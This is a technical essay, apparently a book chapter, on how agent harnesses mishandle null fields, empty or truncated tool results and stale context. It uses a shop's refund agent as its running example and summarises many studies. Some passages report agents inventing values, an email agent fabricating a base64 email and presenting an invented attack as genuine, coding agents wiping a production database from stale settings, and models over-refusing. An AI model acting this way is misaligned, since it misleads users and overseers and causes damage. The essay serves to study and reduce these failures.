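Models also produce nulls themselves, because some APIs require them to. A schema formally describes the fields and types that a piece of data must have. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a strict mode in which the model's output always matches the developer's schema. In this mode, the schema must list every field as required, so developers have to make a field optional by allowing it to be null. *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's example of a weather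 tool whose temperature unit can be text or null. In a bug report by uriva (2024), a collaborator on OpenAI's JavaScript library explains that the library automatically marks optional fields as required and then as nullable.

A null in a tool call can mean that the model left an optional field empty. For example, a customer might explain that the cup in order 5512 was broken, but the agent's refund request might still contain "reason": null. The harness keeps that request in the history, and in a later call the model could treat the null as evidence that nobody gave a reason.

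A model can also return null for a field it could have left out. T_L2 reported in the Google forum thread *Make Structured Output not return null fields* that Gemini filled optional fields with null instead of omitting them. Someone replied that the schema permitted this.

Banning null can be worse, because a null at least shows that something is absent. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models extract structured information from images, tells the model to write "#" in a required text field when it can't find the value, and to choose the first option if the field has a fixed list. The model may write null only if the schema allows it. If a shop applied the same rule to a status field whose first option was "approved", every unreadable status would be recorded as "approved".

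### A null approval limit

Suppose the harness loads the agent's permissions at the start of a session and places this in the context:

```json
{"role": "refund_agent", "currency": "USD", "approval_limit": null}
```

A customer then asks for a $480 refund on a coffee machine that arrived broken, and the claim meets all the shop's other rules. The model could read the null in three ways:

- There is no limit, so the agent should pay the refund.
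- The agent has no authority to approve refunds, so it should pass the request to a manager.
- The limit didn't load, so the agent should fetch it again before doing anything else.

All three readings are reasonable. In English, "no value for the limit" is close to "no limit", and some software does use null for "unlimited". Other software gives a limit only to staff who can approve refunds, so a null means this agent can't approve them. The third reading is right if the staff database was down.

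When the agent can check, it nearly always should. Say an unauthorised refund costs the shop the full $480, while fetching the limit again costs $2 in delay and computing. If *q* is the probability that the null means "no limit", paying at once has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × $480. This is less than $2 only if

*q* > 1 − 2/480 ≈ 0.996

So the agent would have to be at least 99.6% sure of the first reading, and nothing in the field justifies that confidence.

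How often models interpret a null field in each way is unknown, because no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a null field in an agent's context. The removal test could do so, with the same three conditions as in the hold code example. The existing evidence on repairs comes from larger changes, such as making a whole record unavailable or rewording a whole tool result.

### Supplying the value

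The simplest repair is to fill in the missing value, but the harness should do this only when other data determine it. Under the strict rule in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), a blank in a table may be filled only if the question uses its column and the visible evidence determines exactly one value, as when a row contains a total and all but one of its parts. An approval limit can rarely be worked out this way. When it can't, the shop has four other options.

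### Leaving the field out

Omission suits a field when no value it might hold would change what the agent should do. For example, the hold code concerns warehouse stock, so the harness can drop it from the record when the agent is dealing with a refund. Omission is also the right repair before sending a merge patch, since the receiver leaves unmentioned fields unchanged.

The approval limit fails that test. If it doesn't load and the harness drops the field, nothing in the context shows that a limit exists, and the agent may pay any amount. The null, though ambiguous, was the only warning. Settings that strip every null from a record are risky because they remove failed lookups along with irrelevant blanks.

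Agents often act without information they need. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of simulated tasks in which agents take consequential actions, such as issuing refunds and updating records. In 43 of the tasks, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable and tested three combinations of model and harness. Agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than when they had the record, but they still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had queried the tool that should have supplied the record, though they may not have noticed that it was missing.

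When a value is missing, some agents substitute a plausible one. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 agent runs from three models and found this failure repeatedly. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, removed one detail from users' requests and found that GPT-3.5-Turbo then gave tools values that departed from the task in 58% of cases, compared with 19% when they instead removed the descriptions of the tools' parameters. Removing the detail had the larger effect, though the model is old and the measure counts a sensible default as a departure if it differs from the original value.

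### Stating what the null means

The harness can keep the null and add a line such as "A null limit means the staff database did not respond, not that refunds are unlimited."

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, tested clearer tool results in a research assistant for a historical archive. Three models answered questions using two versions of the same results, one that left out key facts about the result and one that stated them. For three of the four kinds of missing fact, the clearer version cut unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points. Some of the clearer versions also told the model how to handle the facts, so stating the facts may not account for the whole reduction.

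The fourth kind concerned identification numbers. The archive numbered its documents and its page scans separately, and nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for something else. Users asked for a scan number when the tool result contained only a document number. The models answered wrongly 100% of the time without a label showing which kind of number it was, and 94% of the time with one. Only 7 of 120 answers correctly stated that the result contained no scan number.

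An explanation may therefore help little when the task needs a missing value and the context contains a similar one. If the shop's handbook is in the context and mentions a $500 limit for human staff, the agent might use that figure however clearly the harness explains the null. A fixed explanation will also sometimes be wrong if null has several causes, for example if the database uses it for managers with no limit and the harness uses it for timeouts.

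### Using an explicit status

A status such as "not_loaded", "not_applicable" or "unlimited" separates these cases. The code that looks up the value has to set the status, because only that code can distinguish a timeout from an empty database entry.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared how often agents invented an answer when the same tool calls returned either a valid but empty result or a message that the data was unavailable. Agents did so in 19.8% of 324 runs with the empty result and 16.0% of 324 runs with the message. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 10 points, so the message may have had no effect. After the message, DeepSeek-V4 never invented an answer, but the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B did in 33% of runs. The experiment changed the whole tool result, and changing one field could have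 a smaller or larger effect.

A wrong status can mislead the agent, such as when a cache marks last month's limit as loaded. A status is also of little use if the agent can't act on it, so "not_loaded" should come with a tool for retrying or a person to ask. Replacing a number with a status can break programs that use the field for calculations, which a separate status field avoids.

### Blocking the action in code

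The refund tool can check the limit itself and issue a refund only if the limit is either a number at least as large as the refund or an explicit "unlimited". Then the model can't cause an unauthorised payment by misreading the null.

Warnings in the prompt are a poor substitute. Lin and colleagues repeated their test with an explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety. For two combinations of model and harness, the number of runs in which the agents acted fell from 23 to 21 out of 43. For the third, it stayed at 20. Neither decrease was distinguishable from chance.

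But the code needs a correct rule for nulls too. A database check that passes when a comparison's result is unknown would approve the $480 refund, and a program that treats null as zero would refuse every refund from an agent with no limit. A block also covers only the actions its author thought of. The agent could still tell the customer that the refund has been approved before the tool blocks the payment.

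The shop can reduce that risk by combining the block with a status, so that the model learns about the problem before it replies:

```json
{"role": "refund_agent", "currency": "USD",
 "approval_limit": null, "approval_limit_status": "not_loaded"}
```

If the agent tries to pay the $480 anyway, the refund tool can return a message that it has paid nothing because the limit did not load, and that the agent should fetch the limit or pass the request to a manager.

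## Empty and truncated tool results that look like success

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a third tool, which searches past refunds, and a customer asks how many refunds they have had this year. The tool returns a success status and an empty list. The customer may really have had none, but the same response can have other causes:

- The query failed. The refund database timed out, and the tool's code caught the error and returned an empty list.
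- The server misread a filter. The agent searched for refunds with the status "paid", but the database uses "succeeded", so nothing matched.
- The agent lacks permission. Its account can see only the refunds it issued itself, and a manager issued this customer's.
- Something cut the response short. The tool fetches the shop's latest 50 refunds and then picks out the customer's, which are older than that.

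A server can also ignore a filter. If the tool misspells the name of the customer email field, the server may return every customer's refunds, and the agent will count far too many.

Most APIs use HTTP, in which the status code 200 means that a request succeeded, but a server can send this code without having understood every part of the request. Many databases also leave out rows the user isn't allowed to see, so a result can be incomplete even when nothing has failed. In these cases the response is valid JSON of the expected shape, so the tool's code doesn't detect a problem either.

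Researchers have tested agents directly with empty, misfiltered and shortened results, often on live APIs, so the evidence here is stronger than for null fields.

### Four calls to one endpoint

*SilentProbe*, published in September 2026, opens with a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. The researchers sent four requests to one endpoint (an API address for a particular kind of request), changing only the job level and company size.

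| Job level | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | "51,200" | 28,417 |
| vice_president | "51,200" | 0 |
| vp | "51-200" | 160,884 |
| vp | not given | 160,884 |

All four responses had status 200 and no error message. The service uses "vp" for vice president and writes the range from 51 to 200 employees with a comma.

An agent that happened to use the service's own terms would correctly report 28,417 vice presidents at companies of that size, while one that wrote "vice_president" would conclude there were none. An agent that put a hyphen in the company-size range would report 160,884, and nothing in the response would look odd. The call with no company size, which covers companies of every size, returns the same count, so the server must have ignored the hyphenated range. If 28,417 is the right count, about 82% of the people in the hyphenated result work at companies outside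 the requested range. This error is more dangerous than the zero, which a careful reader might doubt.

### Where the rule is written

The researchers turned this comparison into an automatic test. For each parameter, they made a base call without it, a call with a valid value, and calls with altered values that a language model might write, such as a synonym or a different format. They compared the number of results and the identities of the first five. If an altered call matched the valid one, the server had interpreted the altered value correctly. If it matched the base call, the server had dropped the parameter. If it returned nothing while the valid call returned records, they counted it as a silent empty result. Any other outcome meant that the server had interpreted the value as something different. They also repeated each base call to see how much the results varied between identical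 calls.

They scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. The outcome depended on where the vendor had stated the rule for the parameter. If the schema gave the permitted values or format in machine-readable form, the altered call produced an error in 111 of 111 cases. If only a sentence in the description gave the rule, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. (Both figures leave out altered values that the server interpreted correctly.)

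Every call went through Monid, a service that offers many vendors' APIs through one interface, and Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the vendor. A validator can enforce only what the schema states. The result therefore shows the value of checking requests against a schema, but gives little evidence of how carefully vendors handle bad requests themselves.

The researchers have ties to Monid, and the endpoints were not a random sample. But they also audited 2,501 public API descriptions independently of Monid, and found a machine-checkable rule for only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found similar behaviour in public research databases. Given plausible but wrong filter names, 10 of 15 APIs returned the full unfiltered count at least once,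 which was up to 691 times too large. Of the 14 APIs that could be tested with an oversized page request, 6 returned fewer records than requested and reported no error.

### What the agents told users

*SilentProbe* also tested twelve models. One parameter took a person's department, and its description gave only one example, "executive". The models chose a value that the service did not accept in all 88 attempts. When the researchers listed the accepted values in the schema, the models made this mistake in none of 89 attempts. Models also did well when the description listed the values in prose, so they had no general difficulty with fixed vocabularies.

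In 94 full runs, the agent ended up with zero records. It tried another value in only 11 of these runs, and none of them recovered. One agent tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", when the accepted value was "it". Another removed the filter and received 42,619,384 records, which was also a silent failure.

Most answers included a hedge, such as a remark that the database might be incomplete. But in 41% of the 94 runs the agent told the user that no such people existed, usually without a hedge, and in 12% it invented a figure.

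The comparison test can't catch every failure. One service described a car's condition as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. The request was valid and the server answered it correctly, so only someone who knew what the user wanted could see the error.

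### Gaps that become findings

A filter is only one place where information can disappear. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. They define a silent failure by three conditions:

1. The tool call appears to succeed.
2. The information it returns is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task.
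3. Nothing adequately tells the agent or the user about the limitation.

They sort failures into seven categories by origin. The database itself may have a limitation. The API may lack all or part of a feature that the database's website offers. The wrapper, the code that presents the API to the agent as a tool, may lack all or part of what the API offers. The agent may be unable to use a good result, or may misread it.

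A language model searched the documentation for likely failures, and an agent ran queries designed to trigger them. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases on 15 databases and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 cases, while the agent's misinterpretation accounted for 5. The researchers chose databases and queries where the documentation already suggested a problem, so 91 in 198 is not an estimate of how often tools fail.

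An agent's summary can present such a gap as a fact about the world, which Singh and colleagues call silent amplification. The website of ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical studies, marks trials that have posted no results. For such a trial, the wrapper returns a success status and an empty list of outcomes, without that mark. A summary that says the trial found no effects would be false, since nobody has reported what it found. A search of EMDB, a database of molecular structures with more than 61,000 entries, returns at most 1,000 records. If an agent counts them and reports that 1,000 structures match, it has mistaken the search limit for the number of matches.

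### How the harness cuts results

Even if the API returns everything, the harness may shorten the result before the model receives it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured this in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from records of system activity. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length, and every cut left broken JSON. The largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window, so lack of space was not the reason for the cuts.

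The fields always came in the same order, so truncation kept removing the same ones. Among the truncated results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of the calls examined and a later list in only 4.7%. The agent also did much worse on faults whose evidence was in the later list.

The truncation may not have caused that difference. When it was reintroduced in a controlled experiment, the agent still named the culprit in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without it. But the agent's median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68, because it had to find the answer another way. In a harder case without an obvious second route, it succeeded in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and 0 of 5 with truncated ones. That result is consistent with truncation causing failures, but the samples are tiny.

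### The email agent and the invented attack

In 2026 the software company madewithlove published a developer's account of how a truncated tool result led to a false alarm. The developer had set up Claude to read each incoming email, sort it and send a short summary by phone. One Sunday the agent reported an email containing a prompt injection. The developer searched the inbox and found no such message. The only email from around that time confirmed a registration for an online conference.

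According to the log, the model first looked for its email-reading script in the wrong folder, and the command failed. It then made more than 25 calls in about 90 seconds, many of them just to check that commands still worked, before it found the script and fetched the email.

The result was about 52 KB. The harness saved it to a file and gave the model a 2 KB preview, with a note that the rest was on disk. The preview showed "body.size" as 0. This was accurate, because an email with several parts stores its text in a separate field named "parts" and leaves the top-level body empty. But the preview had cut off that field, so the message looked blank, and the model never opened the file.

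Gmail encodes the text of emails in base64, which represents data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, so the model's next step was to decode the body. It had not received a body, so it wrote some base64 itself and ran the real decoder on it. The output was a convincing email containing an attack, and the model reported the email as genuine. The invented email named one of the developer's projects, which the real email never mentioned.

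The log did not include the model's reasoning, so why it invented an attack is unknown. The developer suspects that warnings about attacks in the agent's instructions, together with similar examples in its training data, made an attack the most likely thing for it to invent. The earlier repeated failures may also have contributed. Someone with the log could test whether the truncation mattered by resampling that step many times with the full email in place of the preview.

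### Status codes

An explicit error helps most agents. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that could not answer the question and counted dishonest replies, meaning those that asserted an unsupported value or gave a false reason for refusing. When the status was "error", no replies were dishonest. When it was "ok", the rate was 8.1% for empty results and 45.3% for results in which the tool had replaced the value with "REDACTED". The rate was only 3.5% for truncated results, but their text visibly broke off before the requested value, whereas a list that ends after 50 complete records shows no sign that anything is missing.

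*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar pattern in longer tasks. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. In the comparison described in the last section, Kaynar and colleagues found little difference between an empty result and an explicit message, so the benefit of being explicit varies with the model and the wording.

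The status should also give the reason for the failure, as with null fields. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that an agent can't fix a permission denial and should stop and tell the user, while a missing file might call for another path, another command or a report.

A tool can report only the failures it detects, and search tools usually return the closest passages they have, even if none contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the relevant articles from a Wikipedia index and had the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Three of the smaller models declined to answer 83.7% of the questions, up from 24.4% with the ordinary tool. Returning an empty list raised the rate to 79.4%, while showing the irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning raised it only to 29.2%.

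Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, much stronger models, declined only 3.2% of the time after the same announcement. They answered from memory instead and were right on 39% of the questions. Answering from memory can help with Wikipedia facts, but not with a particular customer's refunds, which no model has memorized.

The experiment also assumed a tool that could always detect when the answer was missing. The most sensitive realistic detector, a language model that judged the passages, refused at least once on 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the dataset. It also refused on 28% to 36% of the answerable ones.

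### Truncation notices

A notice that output is missing works better if it tells the agent what to do next. *TurnCost* (2026) found 518 truncation markers in 56,164 tool results from coding agents. The agent's next action narrowed the search after 76.9% of the markers that gave advice, such as to narrow the search, and after 44.0% of the bare ones. Only 50 markers were bare, and the two kinds weren't randomly assigned, so the situations may have differed in other ways. The advice also has to match the agent's tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that suggests handing a long file to a helper agent only if the agent can start one.

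The email agent ignored both the notice and the saved file. Saving long output to a file can reduce accuracy even when agents open it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator and received either its report in their context or a table of contents from which they could read sections. They computed the correct value about as often in both cases, but gave it as their answer less often with the table of contents.

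It is safer to cut between records than at a fixed number of characters, and to put the totals before the data so that a later cut is less likely to remove them. The shop's search tool could return this:

```json
{"status": "ok", "returned": 50, "total_matches": 73, "next_page": "p2",
 "filters_applied": {"customer": "C-208"},
 "filters_ignored": ["year"],
 "refunds": ["..."]}
```

The agent can now see that it has 50 of 73 refunds and that they may come from any year.

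Notices don't help if the model shortens a complete result when it writes the reply. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang found that models in an LLM travel agent corrupted 11% to 13% of the values when they rewrote lists of flights, and silently dropped rows from some of the longest lists. Sending the flight data straight to the user's screen, alongside the model's text, avoided the problem.

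### Applied filters and checks by the harness

The "filters_ignored" field would expose the hyphenated range in *SilentProbe* if the server detects that it ignored something. None of these studies tested such a report on its own. The closest evidence is about rejecting bad requests before they run. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for each of nine real APIs. Without protection, the agents reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time. When the harness rejected any parameter that was not on the API's published list, that rate fell to 21.0%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. The check doesn't catch a valid parameter with a badly written value.

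For such cases, the harness can test the result with extra queries. Dip and colleagues use the rule that the number of records meeting a condition plus the number not meeting it must equal the total. In the people search, 28,417 of the 160,884 vice presidents work at companies with 51 to 200 employees, so 132,467 should work at companies of other sizes. If the server ignores the range in both queries, the two counts add up to 321,768 and the check fails. The check can also fail on a server that works correctly if some companies have a null size, because SQL leaves them out of both groups.

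Dip and colleagues compared several options for what the harness should send the model after a check fails, using tasks with faulty counts. The table gives the share of wrong answers for each option.

| What the harness did | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Added a warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
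| Added a warning and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Many of the open models' wrong answers mentioned the warning and gave the number anyway. Withholding the count reduced wrong answers for every model, but mostly because the models then gave no answer. The open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six new kinds of fault, some of which kept the sums consistent, withholding reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

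Warnings help more when the agent has another way to get the data. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) added a note to suspicious results, naming the problem and listing tools the agent could use instead. The share of tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. When they removed the list of tools, the gain disappeared.

### A permitted way to say that data is missing

Giving the model an acceptable alternative to answering can help a lot. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it replied, and dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. But in the experiment by Dip and colleagues, allowing the model to answer "cannot be determined" had almost no effect without an accompanying warning. These results are compatible because a redacted or corrupted value is itself a sign of failure, whereas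 a wrong count looks like any other number.

General advice to be careful works less well. Kraishan asked two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and they got no better at detecting plausible wrong values. Making a model run the checks itself can make it too cautious. When the three GPT-5.6 models did this, they gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy on tasks with no fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

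Agents may also recognise that a source is useless and keep querying it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested seven agents. After five results in a row that they had judged useless, five of the agents stopped searching to answer on at most 7% of questions. A harness can limit the number of searches and then require either an answer or a statement of what is missing. The refund agent could then tell the customer that it can't see refunds issued by managers, and pass the question to someone who can.

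## Observations and memories that have gone out of date

A tool result can be complete and correct when the harness records it and wrong an hour later. Order 5512 was in transit on Tuesday, and the record listing it as in transit stayed in the context after the parcel arrived. Several research groups have tested this fault directly by changing a fact after an agent has read it, so the evidence relies less on analogy than it does for null fields. However, most of the tests are small, and the researchers introduced the changes themselves.

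### When an observation is stale

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a formal definition. Suppose an agent reads a source *R*, such as a file or a database record, at step *i*, and the harness records the result as the observation *o*ᵢ. If *C*ⱼ is the context at a later step *j*, then

*o*ᵢ is stale at step *j* if and only if *o*ᵢ ∈ *C*ⱼ and *o*ᵢ ≠ readⱼ(*R*)

An observation is stale if it is still in the context but reading its source now would return something different. Tuesday's order record became stale as soon as the shop's database changed, whether or not anyone fetched the order again.

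This definition doesn't depend on age. A stock count may be stale within seconds, while the record of a closed order can stay in the context for a month without becoming stale. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) uses the word differently, for any observation more than a set number of turns old.

A stale observation doesn't always cause an error. In Liu and colleagues' example, a coding agent maintains the software of a shop that offers free shipping on orders at or above a threshold. The agent reads the configuration file and finds a threshold of 100. Someone then lowers it to 50 without telling the agent. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent compares 60 with 100 and wrongly answers no. It would still be right about an order of 120, which qualifies under both thresholds, and an order of 40, which qualifies under neither. Only totals from 50 up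 to just under 100 produce a wrong answer, so a few spot checks could easily miss the problem.

Taken literally, the definition can also include observations that are still true. If the shop's harness fetches an order again and the database times out, the delivery date may come back null. The old record then differs from the new result, although the delivery itself hasn't changed. A system that always replaced old text with the latest result would replace a correct date with an unexplained null.

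### Register, invalidate, reconcile

Liu and colleagues built a system called Concord that sits between the harness and the sources an agent reads. It works in three steps:

1. **Register.** When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its position, the source it came from, the part of the source it covers and the source's version at the time.
2. **Invalidate.** When a source changes, Concord looks up every observation taken from that source and marks the affected ones as stale. An edit to line 200 of a file doesn't affect an observation of lines 1 to 50.
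3. **Reconcile.** Concord repairs the stale text according to a policy that the developer chooses. It can insert the current content, add a warning, leave the text out of later calls or make the agent read the source again.

A similar problem arises when processors keep local copies of data from shared memory. Liu and colleagues borrow the usual solution, which is to track the copies and update or discard them when the original changes.

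The tested version of Concord uses files as sources and identifies each file's version by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. Concord patches small edits directly into the context. An edit is small if the number of tokens stays the same and at most two tokens or a fifth of them change, whichever is more, or if the old and new text score at least 0.78 on a similarity measure. The line with the free-shipping threshold differs in one number, so Concord would patch it. After a larger edit, Concord removes the old observation and prompts the agent to read the file again.

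Changing text near the top of the context also forces the provider to redo earlier computation. OpenAI's Codex agent avoids this by appending a new note.

### Forty tasks with planted changes

To test Concord, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and changed facts the answers depended on, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent had read a changed sentence, the test software restored the original. The file was then correct, but the agent's context still contained the false version.

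Concord was compared with three simpler methods. One left the old text in place. Another added a line to the next tool result saying that the file had been modified. The third gave the agent a tool that showed the old and new text side by side, and required the agent to use it before submitting an answer. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
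|---|---|---|---|
| Old text left in place | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Change alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Forced diff | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Files never altered | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The last row shows that the questions were easy for these models when nothing changed. Concord also used the fewest tokens of the four methods. With Claude Sonnet 5 it used about 503,000, compared with 590,000 when the old text stayed in place and 1,079,000 for the forced diff.

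The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread it, and in only 6 of the other 22. The model decided when to reread, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Concord's perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. It succeeded on all 40 tasks, but its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%, even on tasks of this kind. The prototype detects only edits made through one tool, so it would miss changes that another program made to a file. The correct answers were also real-world facts, and some may have been in the models' training data, which could have raised every score in the table.

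Another limit, which matters more in long sessions, is that Concord repairs observations but not the conclusions the agent has already drawn from them. If the agent has written "orders under 100 pay for shipping" in a plan, that sentence will stay there after Concord has corrected the threshold.

### Stale values in a coding agent

Acting on a wrong value does more damage than answering a question wrongly. In *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, Rapoport (2026) tested actions in Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The agent first read a configuration file. The file then changed in some ordinary way, such as a switch to another branch of the code, and the agent received no notice of the change. Rapoport then asked for a routine job that depended on a value in the file. Each model did each job 12 times.

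| What changed | Error | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone turned on the login requirement | Wrote production settings with it off | 10 | 10 |
| Someone replaced a leaked API key | Wrote the old key into a script | 0 | 12 |
| The database moved to a new host | Wrote the old host into the code | 11 | 1 |
| The settings now pointed to the production database | Ran a cleanup script that emptied it | 10 | 5 |

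In matching runs without the change, neither model wrote a wrong value. Rapoport works for Backslash, which sells security software for coding agents, and the "databases" were small text files. Error rates varied between batches. But the errors were frequent, and the two models made them in different places, so switching to the stronger model would have fixed some and introduced others.

In the seven runs where Opus 5 didn't empty the production database, it reread the settings when it was about to run the script and stopped when it saw that they were for production.

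Sonnet 5 avoided the old API key in another way. In eight runs it wrote a script that reads the key from its file each time it runs, and in the other four it wrote no script and asked first. A program that looks up a value when it needs it doesn't depend on the copy in the agent's context. The shop can do the same by having the refund tool fetch the order's total instead of accepting a figure the model copied from an old record.

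### What refreshing changes

Rereading a source may correct out-of-date information, but it can also disrupt a task that is going well. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. Their agent used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through each task, they replaced one observation with the observation from two actions earlier. They then continued the run twice from the same point, once with a refresh, which queried the environment again and showed the agent the result, and once without.

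They call it a rescue when the refresh turns a failure into a success, and a harm when it does the opposite. The average effect of refreshing is the rescue rate minus the harm rate. In one group of 106 tasks, refreshing after a stale observation rescued 17 and harmed 10, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points. When the observation had been correct, refreshing rescued 2 and harmed 6, a net loss of 3.8 points. (Either average could be due to chance.)

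Another experiment, on a separate set of 65 tasks, tested which part of a refresh helps. The refresh came four actions after the stale observation, and the experiment compared a full refresh with a version that ran the same query but hid the content of the result from the agent.

| Comparison | Change in success (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full refresh against none | +13.9 | 4.6 to 23.1 |
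| Refresh without content against none | +10.8 | 1.5 to 20.0 |
| Full refresh against refresh without content | +3.1 | −4.6 to 10.8 |

The last difference is two tasks out of 65. Its interval includes both zero and a benefit of more than 10 points, so the result doesn't show whether the current information helped.

If the content did add little, something else about the refresh was helping, and the experiment doesn't show what. The extra step might have interrupted a run of mistaken actions. Asking the agent to think again, without a query, raised success by only 1.5 points in nearly the same set of tasks, so rethinking is probably not the whole explanation. The timing may also matter. By the time of the refresh, the agent had taken four more actions and received up-to-date results from them, so it may already have learned what the refresh would have shown. The agents in the Concord test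 rarely had another way to learn the missing fact, and there the current content clearly mattered.

Refreshing observations can do harm, so Xiao and colleagues trained a small program to predict when it would help. Over 300 runs on new tasks, the program raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. It never triggered a refresh when the observations were correct. Simpler rules that refreshed whenever a run looked abnormal raised success by 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points, and the difference between these rules and the trained program could be due to chance.

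### A changed fact can invalidate another

Memories that agents keep across sessions have longer to go out of date, and the agent often has no source to reread. Suppose a shop's agent noted in spring that a customer wants parcels left with the neighbour at no. 9. In autumn the customer gives a new address. Nobody mentions the neighbour, but the note is now wrong because no. 9 was next door to the old address.

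The definition of staleness doesn't cover this case. The note came from a message the customer wrote in spring, and rereading that message would return the same words, so the memory still matches its source even though it is no longer true. To notice that the note is out of date, the agent has to know that a person's neighbours depend on their address, and apply that to a note the new message doesn't mention.

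*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit conflict" for cases where a new message, combined with general knowledge, implies that an old belief is false, but no message says so outright. Sometimes both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In other cases, a change in one attribute makes a belief about another out of date. For example, if a user who cycles to work every day mentions breaking a leg, they can't cycle for now, even though the message doesn't mention commuting.

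Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios, with conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and three questions for each. For the cyclist they are:

- **Direct:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** since the user rides every day, can the assistant draw up a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Planning:** can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. In each group of three, the order is direct, false premise, planning.

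| System | Same attribute | Linked attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 0 / 11 | 9.5 / 0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 1 / 23.5 | 21.5 / 0.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 78 / 32 | 89 / 75 / 43 | 68.0 |

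In the May 2026 benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models without a memory system, though developers have released stronger models since. The totals are less informative than the pattern across questions. A model that could say a fact was out of date when asked directly usually accepted a question that assumed the old fact was still true, and customers often phrase requests that way.

Failure to find the new evidence explains only part of this. LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, and the model still answered 99% of those wrongly. When LightMem stored a new message, it often found the outdated memory too, but it classified only 3.3% of these memories as needing an update.

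Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one example from Chao and colleagues, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the assistant is meant to conclude that the user has moved. The user could also be travelling, so a sensible assistant might ask.

### When the old fact is next to the new one

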